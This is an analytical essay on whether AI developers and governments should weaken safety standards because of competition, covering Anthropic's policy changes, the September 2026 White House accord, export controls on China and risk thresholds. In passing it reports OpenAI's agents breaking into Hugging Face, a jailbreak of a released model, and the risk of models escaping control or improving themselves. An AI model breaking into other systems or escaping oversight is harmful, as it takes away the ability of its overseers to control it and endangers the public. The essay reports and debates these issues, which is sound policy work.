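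Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepts that competition can improve safety. When customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and rivals with the same fault then have to fix theirs. But he argues that competition doesn't get every developer to adopt safe enough practices. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's, which is a long time in AI. He wants regulators to raise the minimum standard as well.

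Adler's criticism is a problem for the argument, whose second step is that the least careful developers set the pace. If they do, an example that improves only the other developers leaves much of the danger in place. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether laggards respond to a good example. Anthropic had the best overall grade. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell from fourth to seventh. Since these are rankings, Meta could have risen partly because xAI got worse. The rankings also can't show whether Anthropic's example caused either change.

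Anthropic's justification for staying at the frontier also requires rivals to follow its example, while its justification for not pausing alone requires them to ignore its example and race ahead. These assumptions are in tension, but both can be true, because rivals give up little by copying a published filter and much more by pausing for six months. In that case, though, the race to the top mostly spreads the less demanding safeguards, and the more demanding ones, which are central to the argument, still depend on regulation or an agreement.

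The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it encourages others to do both. He argues that this is a bad trade if the safety standard at the top is still far too low. Amodei would presumably reply that rivals would build these systems anyway. That is plausible for OpenAI and Google, but they might not build them as quickly without Anthropic competing against them.

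### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had taken the pause commitment as binding. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and pointed to the sentence in which the company committed to one. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety promises, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He says some also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

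In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that people relied on these assurances when they decided whether to support the company, and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, says employees told him in 2022 not to worry because Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says that when the company did push it, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, and that the company has now weakened that too.

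Few of these critics want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it accountable for making the promise. Someone who promises two friends the only spare seat in a car is at fault for making both promises, even if he then chooses sensibly between them.

Defenders reply that Anthropic promised less than people thought. Its policy always allowed for revisions and had an exception for careless rivals. Williams and Freund conclude that its commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Hubinger maintains that he was describing the limits the policy set, and never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't change them. Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core aim of such policies, and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what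 and who relied on it. But he wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

The exception is a weak defence. When Hubinger made his remarks, it covered only an extreme emergency. Even the broader 2024 wording applied only if a rival was careless, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared hadn't arisen. The new policy also permits more than the exception did, since, as thezvi notes, Anthropic could now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. The right to revise the policy is a better defence, but outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company can withdraw as soon as it becomes hard to keep.

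The way Anthropic made the change is easier to defend. It announced the change before any model forced it to choose. Williams and Freund see three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and then use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because the second would tempt the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic could also have drafted the new policy and held it back until the exception applied. Karnofsky says this wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but he thought the old rules were already distorting the company's safety work.

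Even a justified change to a developer's safety commitments can damage its credibility, and anyone making the keep-up argument should account for that harm. A careful developer is supposed to stay at the frontier so that it can influence others, which depends on whether they believe it. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the same transparency.

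### From a conditional pledge to a delay

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the February change, telling TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

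On June 4 Anthropic moved towards a conditional commitment. *When AI builds itself* discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, and reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. At the end of the essay, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, a pledge quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). It still saw little use in stopping alone, which "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation it wanted.

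The pledge's conditions are hard to meet. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues could take the lead. Felstead adds that American antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back products, whereas a company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk. A government could force the last company to join, so the blog Tech Trenches was too dismissive when it called the pledge one "that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse. But nothing in the pledge required Anthropic to act before that last company joined.

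In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, two of which needed coordination with other companies or governments. Anthropic took the first step on its own, promising outside evaluators ongoing access to the company similar to an employee's.

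OpenAI then made the same commitment, according to thezvi. This is some of the better evidence for a race to the top. He adds that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. Hosting evaluators is also a much smaller burden for a company than stopping a training run.

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, which was more expensive. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the company will wait longer if its safety progress by January isn't good enough. The company also introduced a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. During that period, it can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work.

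Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic is the only source for the original date, and it decides when its safeguards are ready and what counts as safety research during the 14 days. Its October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could get the company into legal trouble, so it very probably did postpone something. The waiting period is harder to verify. An embedded evaluator could check which jobs used the new model, but Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will.

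Anthropic's delay, made without a matching promise from its rivals, is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's claim that stopping wouldn't help anyone. The company evidently thought six weeks of security and alignment work was worth losing part of its lead. OpenAI had also stopped some of its training that summer without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. At least two leading developers have now held back alone in the kind of close race where, under the argument, the competitive risk should be too great for anyone to do so.

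The delay is easier to reconcile with the policy itself. Anthropic refused to promise in advance that it would pause unilaterally, but it kept the option, and version 3.1 said so explicitly. Karnofsky also thinks stopping alone could be right in some circumstances, but that they are hard to specify beforehand. Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, though thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would notice in time.

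The delay does weaken the step from "we can't promise to stop for as long as it takes" to "we can't promise to stop". The fear of falling behind is a reason to limit how long a developer waits alone, and six weeks was evidently within the limit. Anthropic could have promised in February to delay for up to six weeks any model that failed its safety standard, even in a close race with a careless rival. It would still have had to define the standard, which Karnofsky rightly calls hard. But it had to judge in November whether its safeguards were good enough, and it will have to again in January.

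## The case for looser rules at home against an adversary state

President Donald Trump's administration shares Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first. It goes further than he does and resists binding safety rules because they could make the United States lose its lead over China. This applies the keep-up argument to countries instead of companies.

Supporters of looser rules argue that an authoritarian lead in AI would be dangerous and hard to reverse. Safety rules slow the country that adopts them, so strict American rules could let China get ahead. If that would be worse than the accidents and misuse that the rules prevent, the United States should hold its companies to looser rules than it would want if China weren't competing.

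Anthropic, which wants stricter rules, provides some of the best support for the first claim. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that dictators have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression. Powerful AI could do that work without them, which might make a regime very hard to remove. An army could also deploy a new capability, such as autonomous targeting, within weeks. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

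Someone can accept all this and still favour strict rules, if they expect the rules to prevent more harm at home than they cause by helping an adversary take the lead. Suppose the rules lower the chance of a catastrophe at home by 2 percentage points, and an adversary's lead would be half as bad as that catastrophe. The rules are then worth having only if they raise the chance of an adversary's lead by less than 4 percentage points.

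### What the administration has said and done

Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The next month, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety wouldn't win the future of AI. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration called the race "America's to win".

When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* adds that he thought winning would help address the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. Later that month, Trump predicted that there would be a winner, a loser and probably no second place, according to Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan*.

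According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump also called the fears about AI a hoax. That is a different argument, because if the risks aren't real, strict rules are a mistake whether or not China is competing. The adversary argument matters more for people like Johnson, who accept that AI poses some risk.

David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, told companies scared of their unreleased models that he supported a decision to slow down, but that they didn't need anyone else's permission. This fits badly with the adversary argument, because if an American slowdown would hand China the lead, it would do so whether the companies or the government chose it. Sacks could answer that when only some companies slow down, another American company can keep the lead, but that depends on the others not slowing down too.

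The administration and its allies have also tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered burdensome. Supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. That is a good reason to have one set of rules, but a strict federal law would solve the problem as well as a lax one. Amodei opposes a federal law that would override state AI laws across the board, as the blogger Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

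### The accord of 29 September

Trump's main response to that summer's security incidents was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that each company developing frontier models should have:

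- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

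The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It includes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The accord also names no auditors and sets no technical standards for them, so a company could have all four layers and still run weak tests. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

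The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law later might make sense. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

None of the four layers depends on what China does. The accord is relevant to differential standards because the administration preferred it to binding rules that might slow the industry. It also shows that even people who fear losing to China don't see every safeguard as a disadvantage. An outside audit probably delays a company much less than a pause in training would.

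### Controls abroad and strict rules at home

Amodei shares the fear of a Chinese lead but wants stricter rules for American companies. In June 2026 he proposed that outside testers assess every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block an unsafe model, under a system modeled on aircraft regulation. He would also have democracies share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries.

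On this view, the lead lets a country adopt strict rules without falling behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would make governments, as well as companies, less willing to put safety first. It thinks that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Testifying for Anthropic to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic also cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from these restrictions, so its estimates need outside checking.

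Amodei thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* If American companies are seven months ahead and new rules delay them by five, they have two months left for the next problem, unless chip controls have slowed China in the meantime. Amodei also wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Slowing down conflicts with that aim if nothing else changes the lead, but not if export controls lengthen the lead faster than safety work uses it up.

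Export controls would stop a Chinese company from buying the best American chips even if it copied all of Anthropic's safeguards. Since September 2025, Anthropic has similarly refused to serve any company whose majority owners are based in China or another restricted region, wherever the company operates. The best reason for judging by nationality is that a government can take over even a careful company's models. Amodei would eventually admit less friendly countries to his coalition if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, so access to chips would then depend partly on a country's conduct.

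Nationality is a poor guide to some other risks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, apparently because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The restriction seems to have covered foreigners inside the United States too, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, and the model went offline within days of its launch. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, so keeping foreigners out wouldn't have solved that problem. The episode also shows that the administration would interrupt the release of a leading American model when it thought the danger was serious enough.

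### What decides between the two conclusions

Trump and Amodei both want to keep China from catching up. In the numerical example, they could agree that an adversary's lead would be half as bad as a catastrophe and still disagree about whether strict rules would raise the chance of that lead by 1 percentage point or 10.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by regulating AI depends on what the rules restrict. ChinaTalk argues that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would use up some, but probably not all, of the lead. Holding finished models back for an extra six months of testing might not shrink it at all, because Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. Amodei's testing rules might therefore shrink the lead less than his November proposal for speed limits on AI that improves itself. If ChinaTalk is right, the United States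 could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

Amodei's approach also depends on controls that are hard to enforce. NDTV reports that Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, and that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions. China can also retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. If China can easily get around the controls, the United States would give up more of its lead by keeping strict rules at home.

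Weak export controls on chips aren't much of an argument for looser safety rules when the government could tighten the controls. Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips, but he has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that Beijing has avoided buying to develop its own industry. He has reasons not to tighten the controls, including a trade truce that keeps China exporting rare earths. Still, a government that thinks the race is too close for safety rules should be very reluctant to let its adversary buy powerful chips. If it will risk some of its lead for trade, it could also give some up for safety.

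### Exemptions for defence

Governments also exempt their armed forces from rules that bind everyone else. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers reasoned that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law already governs military conduct. If a police force later adopts a system built for an army, the Act applies to that use.

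This differs from the argument about China because the exemption depends on how people use a system. It would apply even if no adversary had any AI, and it doesn't give a company looser rules for the chatbot it sells to the public. An army may have good reasons to keep its tests secret, and it may need to do things that no civilian should. These reasons are much weaker grounds for loosening rules meant to prevent loss of control, since a model that escapes from a military data centre could be just as dangerous as one that escapes from a company.

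In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over who should set the limits on military use of Anthropic's models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

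The label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage American systems. The department used it against a domestic company that wanted a stricter standard than the government did. The department's concern was reasonable, because an army can't easily rely on a supplier that might refuse a lawful request in a crisis, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But these are reasons for Congress to set the limits or for the department to choose another supplier. They don't show that a dangerous enough enemy makes an unreliable model safe to put in a weapon.

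In his June essay, Amodei accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, and gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. But he would ban their use against Americans and suggests giving courts or a legal review panel an off switch. He wants the stricter rule at home for these weapons because he fears that a government could turn them on its own citizens.

### Problems with the argument

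Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that people who fear a Chinese "lead" rarely explain what it would consist of. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. However well its model scores on tests, a country still needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers to build and use drones. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly complains that policymakers restricted China's access to chips for fear of "unspecified advantages".

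Anthropic is more specific than this criticism suggests. It separates models' capability from their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and a country's political stability during the transition, and regards capability as the most important. Bauschard's point about factories is also much stronger for drones than for hacking, where a better model may be most of what an attacker needs. But Trump's claim that there may be no second place needs the detail Bauschard asks for. If better defences can offset a lead of a few months in hacking, that lead may not justify giving up much safety.

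A country also gains little from building the most powerful model first if it can't control that model. Suppose a country that drops its safeguards has an 80% chance of being first, but only a 50% chance of controlling the model. With safeguards, it has a 60% chance of being first and a 90% chance of control. Its chance of being first with a model it controls is then 54% with safeguards and 40% without them. Dropping safeguards could still be the better choice if an adversary's lead were much worse than losing control, but the country would be taking a large risk with its own model.

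Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's would obey its government. That seems unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoid those risks. The objection is less damaging to a proposal to loosen paperwork rules than to one that would loosen the rules on alignment and sealed test environments, because Americans would need those safeguards to benefit from an American victory.

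The case for looser rules also has no obvious stopping point, because it applies both to a country trying to catch up and to one trying to keep its lead. Trump said in September that the United States was "leading by a lot" and treated this as another reason not to slow down. Anthropic itself expects an ongoing contest and says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Philosophers of war use the term "supreme emergency" for a danger so grave that it might suspend ordinary duties for a while, but it is hard to justify suspending them for an emergency that continues whether a country is winning or losing. A government could avoid this problem by stating in advance how large a lead would be enough for stricter rules. Amodei's limit at least allows more caution as the lead grows, though he hasn't said when the lead would be large enough to stop extending it.

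### The view from China

The Chinese government can make the same argument. If a lead in AI lets one country dominate another, an American lead threatens China, and Chinese officials have a reason to keep their safety rules light. Americans may reply that a democracy would use its lead better, but even if true, that won't reassure a government that the United States openly hopes to contain. According to Anthropic's paper, after the company announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun.

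Bauschard cites a 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics on an even worse possibility. If Beijing thought American companies were close to an overwhelming advantage, it might act against Taiwan or attack American AI projects before that advantage became permanent. This warning comes with no evidence that China plans to do either, but it means that a longer lead isn't automatically safer.

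Chinese officials present their position as a defence of shared access to AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a global organisation for cooperation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times* attacking Amodei's September plan as an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper speaks for one side, but it is partly right, since Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and keep it behind. He would say that this makes a slowdown safe for democracies. But the chip controls also make it harder for Beijing to believe that the Americans asking for restraint are mainly worried about safety.

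## The case for one standard whatever rivals do

American and Chinese officials can each cite the other country's programme as a reason for light rules at home. A schoolteacher in Kenya faces danger from both countries' models and has no say over either. A dangerous Chinese model doesn't excuse a dangerous American one, because each adds to her risk. People who want a single standard for every developer think nobody may impose more than a certain level of risk on the public, even if a rival already does.

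A single standard would still allow some risk, just as we let people drive even though every driver endangers strangers a little. Its requirements would depend on how dangerous a model is, so a company that makes a small translation tool would have less to do than a frontier developer, and the same would be true of a Chinese company that makes such a tool.

### How an absolute limit works

An absolute limit sets the highest acceptable probability of a specific harm over a stated period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Most safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but not how likely it is to hurt anyone.

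A developer can check its model against a fixed risk limit without considering rivals' models. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. A developer estimates its new model's risk at 1 in 2,000. It adds safeguards, estimates again and gets 1 in 6,000. That is still too high, so it must find better safeguards or stop.

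Cost can still matter below the limit. British nuclear regulators consider the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to any one member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Many industries use a similar pair of limits.

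A limit can be looser than it appears, depending on how it is defined. If it covers only harm within a year, it misses a biological weapon that takes three years to build. A limit on each model also doesn't cap the total across all models, so the regulator would have to tighten it as more companies reached the frontier.

Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers took their rivals' expected models into account, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. For example, a developer that expects a rival to release a dangerous model in the spring may decide that releasing its own in the winter adds little risk. The rival reasons the same way about the first developer, so both release their models, even if neither would have done so without its forecast.

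The paper doesn't fully endorse a single standard, though. For harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, it prefers to limit marginal risk, and it accepts that a company may consider whether a competitor is about to release something similar. Its main reservation about absolute limits is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, and that a strict limit gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. It therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for any decision.

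That seems right for now, because a nuclear operator has decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, whereas a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model escapes is an educated guess. But Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers should publish their guesses so that outsiders can criticise them. The paper is part of a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end badly. They reviewed five company frameworks and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after its safeguards were in place. They want developers to stop when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits. This is looser than a fixed limit in one way, since a company that expects its model to cure cancer could justify a great deal of risk.

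### Competitors' standards in other industries

Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Each manufacturer has to show that its own aircraft meets this standard. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019, but they did not let Airbus test less. A nuclear operator likewise has to meet the conditions of its own licence, however badly another operator runs its plant.

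A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective enough for its patients, and it couldn't defend itself by pointing to a rival that had skipped its trials. Regulators do compare drugs with existing treatments, and they may approve a toxic cancer drug when the alternatives are worse. But the patient who takes that risk also gets the benefit and can refuse the drug, while a schoolteacher in Kenya can't refuse the risks of a frontier model.

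Regulators also compare risks when they choose a limit. Koessler and colleagues report that the US nuclear regulator considered the risks of coal, a competing source of electricity, when it set its goals. Those goals applied to nuclear plants in general, so no operator could use another operator's record as an excuse.

The US Food and Drug Administration clears many medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which may be a competitor's. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson got clearance for a surgical mesh by comparing it with Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen the next year, but Johnson & Johnson's mesh stayed on sale, and later devices were cleared by comparison with it. Clauses that let an AI developer relax its safeguards to match a rival's could lower standards in a similar way, as each developer's weaker safeguards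 become grounds for the next to relax its own.

Aviation and drug regulators can enforce their standards against every company that sells in their market, which makes it easier to ask each one to comply. American AI companies have no such regulator. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared a planned executive order on AI to the FDA. Trump postponed the order hours before the signing, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) objects that the FDA doesn't drop its approval rules because they inconvenience drug companies. The draft order was also voluntary, and its strongest provision on developers would have given the government 90 days of access to some models before launch.

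### Who holds the view

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, is one of the best-known supporters of a single standard. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that when OpenAI published its competitor clause in April 2025, he said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus told them the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, drove the company's decisions.

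In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Tegmark argued that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drugmakers and restaurants do. He also wanted to ban recursive self-improvement for everyone. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he calls the argument about China a red herring, because the Chinese government would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. Beijing plausibly wants to keep control of any such model, but it could fail, and a model it fully controlled could still be used against other countries.

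Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly. He described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He asked other researchers whether they should stay quiet because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building partly because they fear competitors who are less responsible.

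Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he said he hadn't personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead, but thought the industry's "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could be used to justify pushing ahead. His account and Marks's are good evidence of how people inside these companies reason, but they don't show that a company has already given up a particular safeguard because of that reasoning.

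Two other resignations from 2026 are weaker evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote in February of "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026), but he didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT.

PoweredbyAI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* recounts Tegmark's argument that the companies are partly responsible for their own predicament because they resisted binding regulation. A developer that says it can't risk being careful while its rivals are careless has a good reason to want a law that binds them all.

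### Law as a common floor

Voluntary agreements don't hold companies to one standard. In the White House accord of September 2026, the companies say they "believe" that each of them "should" have certain controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly to set standards. A law can do better, but only if it contains a standard.

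California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly doesn't hold developers to one standard whatever rivals do. It requires developers with very large models and annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it sets no maximum level of risk, and each company writes its own framework. A company could therefore include a clause that lets it relax its safeguards in response to competitors, and still comply with the law by following its framework. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53, which thezvi takes as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and another "for real".

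The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Developers can show that they comply with its safety rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and not to go ahead with any model that doesn't meet them. But the companies choose the criteria themselves, so this isn't a common limit either.

The code lets a developer do a lighter assessment if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison, so a rival's unguarded model wouldn't qualify. But the code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model's weights are available for anyone to download. That is reasonable if the only concern is theft, because a thief would gain little, but it allows one company's open release to lower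 the security the code requires of another.

In a liability case, a court decides after the harm whether a company took reasonable care. Matching the rest of the industry helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee success. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could reason the same way about AI safeguards. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit can't replace rules that apply beforehand.

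Amodei wants both. In November 2026 he proposed five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes:

- Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as for its release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
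- Government agencies or testers they license would test and audit models. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
- Independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Regulators could extend the wait.
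- Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without meeting matching safety and security standards.

The second and fifth principles come closest to an absolute limit, since a regulator could stop a training run whatever a rival was doing. They would also cover models that never leave the company, which matters for loss of control. But the regulator would have to decide what counts as unacceptable, and a president worried about China could appoint one who set a very lax standard. Thezvi supports the risk assessments and tests but doubts they would constrain companies, because a company could manipulate its own reports.

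Amodei wants states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. That is hard to reconcile with a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, in criticisms quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model.

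The companies may also set standards among themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Brokers generally must join that authority to do business with the public. An AI version would need a similar requirement to bind a company that preferred to stay out.

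### Reaching foreign developers

Unlike export controls, none of these laws depends on a company's nationality. The EU's Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. SB 53 covers companies according to their computing power and revenue, so a large Chinese developer serving Californians could fall under it, although the state might struggle to collect a fine. A federal law based on Amodei's principles could keep an unsafe Chinese model off the American market, but American inspectors couldn't enter a data centre in Hangzhou without China's agreement.

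Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could join EU members in requiring independent audits and pre-deployment testing for access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal, which would apply equally to American and Chinese companies. It would put real pressure on a company that sells subscriptions, but would do much less about weights that anyone can download, a military project, or a model that escapes during training.

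### The renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

The United States has given up a dangerous technology before without waiting for its main adversary to do the same. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. His government had concluded that the weapons were unpredictable in battle and added little to the nuclear deterrent. Some advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

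The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but didn't provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme and created a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

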